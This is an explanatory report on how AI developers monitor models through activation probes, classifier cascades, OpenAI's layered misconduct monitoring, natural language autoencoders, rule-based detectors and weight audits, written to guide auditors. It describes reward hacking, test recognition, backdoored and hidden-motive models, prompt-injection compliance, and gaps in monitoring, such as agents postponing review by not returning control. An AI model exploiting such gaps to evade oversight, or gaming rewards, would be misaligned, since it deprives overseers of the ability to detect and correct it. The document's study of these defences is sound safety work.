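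The last column also needs careful reading, because it combines the error rates into one weighted figure, which Kramár and colleagues used to choose thresholds and compare methods. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. This weighting is reasonable for a product with a huge number of users, but it means that a probe that misses seven out of eight long attacks can have a weighted error of only 3.53%. An auditor should therefore ask for the separate error rates and the weights behind any summary figure.

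Even the selected probe missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They report that the findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. Those probes may differ from the tested ones, so these figures indicate what such a probe can do but do not measure the live system's performance.

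An automated search also produced some of the best designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Designs from late in the search included complicated gating and comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the researchers' prompts asked for crazy suggestions. An auditor can still run such a probe and measure its errors, but there may be nobody who can explain why it has each part.

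### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 turns, of which 100 contain misconduct. A probe that catches 99% of the bad turns and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones would be excellent by the standards of the table above. It would flag 99 bad turns and 9,999 good ones, so only about one alarm in 102 would be real. A person who spent three minutes on each alarm would need about 500 hours to read them all.

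Raising the threshold would cut false alarms but miss more misconduct. Developers instead tend to keep the threshold low and send whatever the probe flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer. If that reviewer also has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, 98 real cases and about 100 false ones remain, which is few enough for a person to read.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. If harmless chemistry homework triggers both detectors, the reviewer will confirm many of the probe's false alarms. An auditor needs error rates measured on the whole chain, because multiplying the detectors' separate rates could make the chain look much better than it is.

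Google's version of this design, called a cascade, uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if the score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and has a language model decide the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that handing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the reduction in error.

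### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which monitors both the prompts and the model's replies. The researchers wanted to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker can tell the model to call reagents "food flavorings", and a filter that checks only the reply may misclassify it as a recipe. A detector that also checks the request is more likely to detect the attack.

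The probe reads activations from every layer and updates its score as the model writes. This makes training difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations share the same opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by first averaging the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not cause a conversation to be flagged. They then weighted each position's penalty in proportion to e raised to the power of its averaged logit, so a position with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for giving the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

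At run time, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average and needs only one stored number. An auditor who recomputed the scores with the training formula would get slightly different values even if nothing was wrong.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation. The system then combines the two logits:

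final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh the probe. The probe still affects both whether the classifier runs and the final decision. An auditor investigating a refusal would need both logits.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on all traffic.

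The probe and the second classifier also made less similar mistakes than two external classifiers did, as a cascade requires. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

Hired attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack worked on all eight. The researchers describe this as the lowest discovery rate among the systems they tested, at 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts against 0.019 for the previous generation. But one discovery is very little to base a rate on, and if the attackers had found four, the new system would have looked slightly worse than the old one. The evidence that the system needs little compute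 and rarely refuses is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses probes to watch for misconduct by the model itself. It described the system after the Hugging Face attack, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). These activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't tell within another 30 minutes whether the alert is false.

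The post of 29 October set out the system in more detail. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on that post, it has four layers:

- **Layer 0:** Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that follow.
- **Layer 1:** An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
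- **Layer 2:** An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment.
- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Random sampling is the right kind of check, since a log of alarms omits whatever the probes missed, but it is weak for rare events. In the example with 100 bad turns in a million, a probe with 99% recall misses one, and a 5% sample has a one in 20 chance of including it. If recall were 50%, the sample would contain two or three of the 50 missed turns among about 49,500 others, and the reviewer would still have to recognise them. A sample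 of this size could show that a probe is failing badly, but it could not distinguish 99% recall from 95%.

False alarms limit how people can respond to alerts. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't repeat the base-rate calculation with its real numbers.

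According to the August post, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the agents being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. The probes can account for very little of that, so most of it almost certainly goes to the reviewers and investigators. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model.

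#### Which traffic skips the probes

The August post says this monitoring is mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A reader would reasonably conclude that the probes cover the most important training runs. The exemption mentioned earlier, for frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, comes from NDTV Profit's report on the October post.

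Diario TI's account is otherwise fuller but does not mention the exemption. It does not contradict NDTV Profit, because it describes the traffic covered by the whole system, and some of that traffic could bypass the first layer. OpenAI may have changed the design after August, or the August post may have described the general pattern. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes". The phrase is ambiguous, but it most likely means that the probes flag too much of the exempt traffic for screening to save any work.

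If the report is right, the AI reviewer checks all traffic from these workloads, so nothing escapes review because a probe missed it, and the exemption does not reduce coverage. But the workloads do lose a source of evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Diario TI reports that OpenAI believes its advanced models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. An internal signal would be most valuable in those models.

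The timing also differs. A probe scores every token, but NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks the exempt traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring and found that an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act without returning control to the user. They also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring between May and July may have gone unreviewed because the system did not check the agent's summaries.

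### Probes for reward hacking

Models also learn reward hacking during frontier training, and probes from Goodfire detect it. The researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find a direction for reward hacking by difference in means, the same method that is used to find refusal directions. They then searched for the internet texts that activated the direction most. One was about manufacturers who design computer processors to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described an image-mapping system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither text resembles the synthetic examples, which is good evidence that the direction tracks something like gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the synthetic code.

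Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the chain of thought miss. Both claims matter for the frontier runs that OpenAI reportedly leaves to reviewers that read text. However, Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these claims. The second claim is also only useful alongside the false-alarm rate, because a probe that flagged everything would catch every case the other monitors missed.

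Reward hacking was common here, unlike the behaviour in the earlier example. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for AI agents. If half of 1,000 runs involve hacking, a probe with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate gives 495 true alarms and five false ones. But if 96% of runs involve hacking, an alarm that always sounded would be right 96% of the time. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a developer's report that 96% of a probe's alarms were correct without knowing how common the behaviour was.

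### Written rules in place of one trained threshold

A trained probe's weights don't show which concepts it detects, because they combine everything that distinguished one set of training texts from another. A probe for hate speech may therefore respond partly to discussions of ethnicity. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) propose detecting small concepts separately and combining them in written rules, similar to the rules security teams share for detecting malicious software.

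They call the small concepts cognitive elements. The 23 in their study include making a threat, asking someone to click on something, and discussing taxes. The process has four steps:

1. For each element, a language model writes a few hundred short examples.
2. The monitored model rewrites each example while under instruction to think about the element, and the researchers record activations from its attention layers.
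3. A small neural network learns to detect each element from those activations, five tokens at a time.
4. While the monitored model runs, software notes which elements have appeared and checks them against the rules.

The rule for tax scams, for instance, fires if the conversation involves both a threat and taxation. When a rule fires, it can stop the model, replace its answer or trigger steering. Adding the detector to Mistral-7B, a small open model, slowed it by less than 1%.

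Across nine kinds of misuse, the rules averaged 96% balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the rate of correctly passing harmless cases), compared with 92% for classifiers trained directly on each kind. The rules' larger advantage was that they raised fewer false alarms on harmless conversations about similar subjects. For phishing, the direct classifier flagged 35% of these conversations, while the rule flagged almost none. The rules also worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin as in English, unlike the floor on the Assistant Axis.

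Language models generated the misuse conversations, the harmless counterparts and the training examples, which probably made the task easier. On ordinary conversations from outside the study, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% for the DialogueSum collection and 8.8% for UltraChat. At 8.8%, a service with a million harmless conversations would get 88,000 false alarms.

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that rules make the system auditable. Rules are certainly easier to criticise, because anyone can find flaws by reading them that would not be visible in the weights of a trained probe. For example, the tax rule will miss a scammer who flatters the victim instead of making threats. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so it would cover a neutral school essay.

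Readers can even catch mistakes in the rules. The paper's readable version of the phishing rule includes asking someone to *grant* something, which is element 5 in the paper's list, but the formula beneath it uses element 6, asking someone to *provide* something. This is probably a slip in the paper, but in a live system it would mean the software applied a different rule from the one a regulator had approved.

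Verifying that a rule works is at least as hard as verifying a probe. Each word in the rule stands for the output of a trained network with its own threshold, so "threat" means whatever that network learned from its examples. The auditor has to test each of these networks as well as the rules that combine their outputs.

The time window is another setting to check. In the experiments it usually covered the whole conversation, so one element at the start and another at the end could together satisfy even a precisely worded rule. If a detector wrongly reported an element in one five-token segment in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would do so at least once in about a third of 400-segment conversations.

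An auditor is probably better served by a system that comes with both the written rules and the measured error rates of every element, because the auditor can then see what the developer intended to catch and how well the software catches it. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave for future work whether an attacker could do the harm without activating the elements.

### What an auditor needs from a probe

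The weights are the easiest part of a probe to give an auditor because the file is small. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe that reads every layer has 188,416 weights and one constant. An auditor who also has the choice of layers, the pooling code and the recorded activations can recompute any score. This would confirm that the stored score was calculated correctly, but not that the probe detects what it is named for.

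The auditor needs the training data and must know who labelled it. Google used cybersecurity experts for its short attacks and synthetic conversations for its multi-turn ones. Anthropic's probe was trained on scores that another classifier assigned, so it may miss the same things that classifier misses. The auditor can also check what the data leaves out, such as the long prompts missing from most of Google's training. An auditor should test the probe on texts the developer has never used, because a probe can score very well on a test set just because it resembles the training set.

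The threshold needs its own record because raising it can disable a probe without changing any weights. In the two-number example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.7 would stop (3, 1), whose projection is 2.6, from triggering the alarm. The auditor should see how the developer chose the threshold, including how it weighed misses against false alarms, and the resulting error rates on real traffic. In a cascade, the same applies to every threshold and to the weights that combine the scores.

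All of these can be correct today but have been different on the day of an incident. A change history should record when each version of the probe, the threshold and the monitored model was live. The model's version matters because further training changes its activations, so a probe built for Claude Sonnet 4 may not work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The history should also cover the reviewers behind the probe. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more running on GPT-5.6 Sol than on its sibling models Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. Switching reviewers could therefore weaken the whole alarm even if none of the probe's files changed.

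## Turning internal signals into something a reviewer can read

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance, but a reviewer investigating strange behaviour often doesn't know what to test for. The raw activations won't help, because each one is just a long list of numbers (5,120 in the open model Qwen3.6-27B), with nothing to show which directions matter or what they mean.

One established tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits an activation into a small number of learned directions called features. Somebody then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading texts that activate it. Newer tools use a language model to write a description or an example text directly. Their output is much easier to read, but it can be wrong even when it is fluent.

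### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns text back into an activation. Training works as follows:

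1. The researchers run text through the original model and record an activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h inserted in place of one token's starting vector. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and outputs an estimate, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ.

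The researchers scale every activation to length 1. If h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, they compare the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (NLA's error ÷ error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, an error of 0.08 explains 80% of the variance. The NLAs in the study reached 60% to 80%.

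This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They also penalised the verbalizer for large changes in its output. These steps keep the descriptions readable, but their style and some of their assumptions therefore come from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

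### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and seldom mentioned any other foreign language.

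This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is a good use of a read-out because the final evidence is a set of files that a reviewer can examine without trusting the NLA.

Another case was harder to interpret. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy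 rather than planned to deceive. A reviewer who searched the descriptions for "deception" without checking where it occurred could easily have concluded the opposite.

### Recognising a test without saying so

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so developers look for signs of this in what a model writes. They can also use NLAs to look for signs that never appear in the text. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether the description referred to being tested. They counted a transcript as positive if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

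Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the rate as 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real Claude.ai conversations. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

No one can directly check whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers tried to change how often it did and checked whether the measured rate changed too. Steering the model towards or away from test recognition moved the rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, although several of the differences were within noise. These results are decent evidence that the measurement tracks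 something real.

The 26% figure depends heavily on the rule that a transcript counts if even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so it is not an estimate of how often the model recognises a test. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The low rate on real conversations suggests that the judge errs less often than that in ordinary use, but tests contain more wording that it could mistake for recognition.

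The method can also miss what the model states in its own output. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50 tokens usually fell outside the short stretch where the suspicion appeared, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not include it.

### An auditing game with a known answer

The researchers also tried NLAs on a model whose hidden motive they knew. Anthropic had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, and its habits included adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor, and it succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model flaws.

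Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. That is a large relative gain, but most attempts still failed. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. When the auditor could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, simple searches worked well and the NLA added nothing.

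Two choices probably improved the NLA's results. First, the researchers read activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws. The output of NLAs at two-thirds depth included individual habits but never the reward-model terms. A reviewer with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. Second, the researchers added a clause to an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but the results are not directly comparable with older ones.

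An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. It is therefore a tool for investigating chosen moments, whereas a probe takes little enough compute to run all the time.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

A false description can still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. The name was wrong, but it pointed the reconstructor to the right subject. Even a score of 80% leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could include the detail a reviewer cares about.

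Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstructor depends on the truth of a description by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Results for individual transcripts were too noisy to make the reconstructor a reliable fact-checker.

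*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between two games. In training, the verbalizer only has to help the reconstructor find one activation. A reviewer has to decide which of several competing accounts of that activation is true, but training never requires a description to rule anything out.

Denamganaï tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor in place of the reviewer. The reconstructor ranked the right account above accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival account differed by a single false claim, the reconstructor ranked the right one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The task should be harder for a human reader, who doesn't have access to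 the true activation as the reconstructor does.

This small experiment, from a draft paper, assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true, although such descriptions often contain false claims. The rival descriptions also differ only on facts that can be checked against the conversation. Reviewers care far more about claims such as "the model intends to mislead the user", which would be much harder to test.

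A verbalizer can also draw on its own knowledge. In the auditing game, the researchers built the verbalizer from the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained traces of the fictional Oxford study. When a description named the study, the information may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing. The auditor would still have learned something true about the model, but not necessarily what the model was computing at that token.

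More training does not reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training even as descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

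In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on tasks closer to an audit, such as detecting a fabrication that the model didn't disclose. Every score improved early in training, but further training lowered some of them. Versions that can read several layers and token positions made fewer false claims. A developer who reports only a reconstruction score therefore omits how well the NLA performs on audit tasks, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

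In NLA output, broad themes are more often true than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more often true than claims that appear once. A reviewer can also check statements about the conversation against the conversation itself. None of these methods can confirm a statement about the model's own reasoning.

### Example texts that activate a direction

A tool can also return an example instead of a description. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model, which they call a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM), to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Given a direction that tracks grief, it should write a text whose activations point in that direction, though the text need not contain the word "grief".

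The score of a text x for a direction v is the highest cosine similarity that any of its tokens reaches:

score = max over tokens t of cos(v, h(t))

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 1), the projection is 2.6 and the activation's length is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the cosine is 2.6 / 3.16 ≈ 0.82. The researchers used this score as the reward when training the MAEM. Anyone with the original model can run the text through it once, read the activations at the stated layer and recompute the score. An NLA description has no equivalent check, because its reconstructor is another trained network.

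All the results below come from one MAEM for Qwen3.6-27B. The comparisons are with an NLA for the same model and with a search for the most activating passages in ten million tokens of web text.

| Task | MAEM | NLA | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to unseen activations | 0.82 (best of 8) | 0.61 (best of 2) | 0.57 |
| Identifying the concept behind a steering vector, 334 text concepts | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
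| The same for 119 persona behaviours | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Naming the unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Naming the unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The cosine comparison uses eight MAEM texts for every two NLA descriptions so that their total lengths are about equal. It favours the MAEM, which was trained to maximise this score, while the NLA was trained to write descriptions for its reconstructor. The other tasks are fairer. The two methods do about equally well on steering vectors, and the NLA is clearly better at naming an unstated link, such as "bear" when a model has to complete "The large mammal whose name rhymes with 'chair' appears on the state flag of".

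De Schamphelaere and colleagues also planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model produce a set response. When the trigger was an ordinary word, such as "Norway", 69% of the MAEM texts for the direction that detects the trigger named it, but none did when the trigger was a three-digit code. The 69% counts only whichever sign of the direction worked better, and the figure falls to 35% when both signs are counted. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to read the output for both signs and would probably miss a numeric code.

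Recomputing the score confirms that the text activates the direction, but not that the text shows everything the direction responds to. Descriptions of SAE features that another model wrote from MAEM texts covered only 38% of the real passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus passages. MAEM texts resemble each other too much, so a reader may see only one of a feature's uses. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature. Corpus search supplies more varied examples, so it is a useful companion to MAEM despite looking weak in the table above.

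### Meeting a malicious instruction and obeying it

A read-out can be accurate but measure something other than what the reviewer needs to know. For example, a user might ask an AI agent when the next yoga class is, and a calendar entry might contain a planted instruction to send an email first, an attack called indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads the entry has been exposed to the instruction but may ignore it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied whether monitors can distinguish, before the agent acts, between an agent that has only read the instruction and one that will follow it.

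Sinha ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, calendar and file tools. Of 280 cases, 40 contained no attack, 99 contained an attack that the agent ignored, and 141 ended in an unsafe tool call. Each case had three steps and the tool call came at the third, so a monitor could give at most two steps of warning.

A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others mostly learned to detect whether an attack was present. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the tool call, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the attack and 18 of the 40 clean ones. Only 55% of its alarms came from unsafe cases, which made up 50% of the set.

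Sinha measured this with AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the tool call, the probe scored 1.000 at separating attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones, but only 0.672 at separating unsafe cases from attacked-but-safe ones.

Sinha fixed this by retraining the monitors on attacked cases only, so that the presence of an attack no longer revealed the answer. The score for the same kind of probe rose to 0.763, and a stronger probe reached 0.853, so the activations did carry information about whether the agent would comply. But a simple classifier that read only the visible text reached 0.855, so the internal signal had no advantage here. With related tasks kept out of the test, the activations scored 0.795 and the text scored 0.780.

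NLA descriptions of the same activations did much worse. A classifier trained on them scored 0.570 with one description per activation and 0.704 with three. One description of a clean calendar task referred to a savings balance that appeared nowhere in it. Sinha used a single released NLA and cut its descriptions at 80 tokens, much shorter than usual, so a better set-up might recover more. Qwen itself scored 0.615 when asked to predict its next action, although it was nearly perfect at noticing the attack.

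The mistake took different forms in two other small models. In Mistral-7B, the probe trained on unsafe cases against all others did predict compliance, but it ranked attacked-but-safe cases below clean ones. Most of the probe's negative examples were attacks the agent had ignored, so it had learned to treat those as safe. Training only on attacked cases gave good results in all three models, with scores of 0.896 in Mistral and 0.912 in OLMo-2.

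All three models have about seven billion parameters, and nobody tried to fool the monitors, but the lesson about evaluation should carry over to larger systems. A developer who reports that a monitor separates attacks from clean traffic has not shown that it predicts what the agent will do, so an auditor should ask for results on attacks that failed.

### Reading the weights without running the model

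A model's activations show how it processes particular inputs, but its weights determine what it would do on any input. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested whether a language model could find faults in a network by reading only its weights. Nusrat and Nusrat built small networks to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy. Each network had to send requests that broke any of four written rules to a physicist and pass the rest to automated planning.

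The researchers planted faults through the training data. In one set of examples, every request that broke the rule about the jawbone also broke the rule about dose hot spots, so the networks learned to ignore the jawbone rule. Claude Opus 5.5 then received the rules and the weights as text, with no tools and no test cases. If it ran out of time or space, the researchers asked for a final answer and recorded it as a forced verdict.

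| Networks | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| 12 with one rule hidden | Named the rule in all 12 |
| 3 with a shifted dose threshold | Found the shift in all 3 |
| 3 with a hidden trigger | Found 1, made a false claim about 1 (forced), passed 1 as correct |
| 5 healthy | Cleared 2 unforced and 1 forced, raised 1 false alarm (forced), reached no verdict on 1 |

Opus 5.5 also repaired all 16 faults it found, changing a median of three weights. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions. Edits based on wrong verdicts introduced new errors. The edit for the false alarm made 2,018 correct decisions wrong out of about 420,000. The edit for the false trigger claim made 1,181 wrong, all on requests that a physicist should have seen.

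The study produced 49 claims about faults across several language models and methods, and four were entirely false. All four attributed the fault to the jawbone rule. When the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the rules without any weights, it picked the jawbone rule as the likeliest failure all three times. The false claims therefore seem to have been guesses that could have been made without the network. A blind run like this takes little effort and would be a sensible control for any read-out written by a language model.

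The failure to clear healthy networks matters most to an auditor, because an audit must be able to end in a pass. The set-up may partly explain this failure, since a safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks. But ordinary testing did better. Running all 21 networks from the main experiment on test requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty network from every healthy one. Simple statistics on the weights, chosen with the fault types in mind, also found every hidden rule and shifted threshold.

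The largest of these networks had 4,801 parameters, while current language models have billions. Nusrat and Nusrat cite work by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra examined the weights of two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model and could not tell which one had learned to agree with its user. They also cite proofs that someone can hide a trigger in a model so that no efficient inspection of the weights will find it. For now, reading weights is a way to explain or repair a fault in a very small network, and failing to find a fault should be treated as weak evidence that there is none.

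### What a read-out can support

A reviewer can treat a read-out as a lead and then look for evidence elsewhere, as Anthropic did with the mistranslated training data. If its error rate has been tested, a read-out can also support a prediction. A probe that scores 0.853 on attacked cases can help a reviewer decide which agent runs to examine.

Supporting a claim about why a model acted requires an intervention, such as steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". That supports the claim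 that the plan affected the rhyme, but with half the attempts failing, it is unclear how much of the plan the description captured.

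## Testing whether a signal causes the behaviour

A signal can predict a behaviour perfectly without helping to cause it. Suppose a model's later layers use only the first number of a two-number activation, and the model refuses whenever that number is above 2. If the second number rises and falls with the first in ordinary text, it will predict refusals very well, but changing it will not affect them. For example, changing the activation from (3, 1) to (3, −1) leaves the first number at 3, so the model still refuses.

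Recording alone can't show whether a signal causes a behaviour while measurements of the two move together. An auditor has to intervene by running the same model on the same input, changing only the signal, and comparing the outputs. The software should pick tokens the same way both times, for instance by always taking the most likely one, so that any difference comes from the intervention rather than chance.

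The change in behaviour may come from a different part of the intervention than the auditor supposes. Removing the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08). The model stops refusing because the first number has fallen below the threshold of 2, even though v gives most of its weight to the second number, which the later layers don't use.

### Removing, inserting and swapping

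Auditors can remove a signal to test whether a behaviour, such as refusal, depends on it. If the model stops refusing, something in what they removed was necessary for refusal on those inputs. If the model still refuses, the result is harder to interpret, because later components may compensate for the loss or the model may counteract the steering.

The auditor also has to choose what to replace the signal with. The simplest choice is zero. Another is resampling, which uses values from other inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that the two methods' results for the same neurons disagreed completely, so a description of a test is incomplete unless it says how the signal was replaced.

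Inserting a signal tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. This cannot show that the model normally uses that signal, and a strong push in almost any direction may change the output.

Swapping activations between two runs, known as activation patching or an interchange intervention, requires two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, a model should complete "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". If the second half is changed to "Anna passed the salt to", the answer should be "Tom". The auditor runs both prompts, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first answer changes from "Anna" to "Tom".

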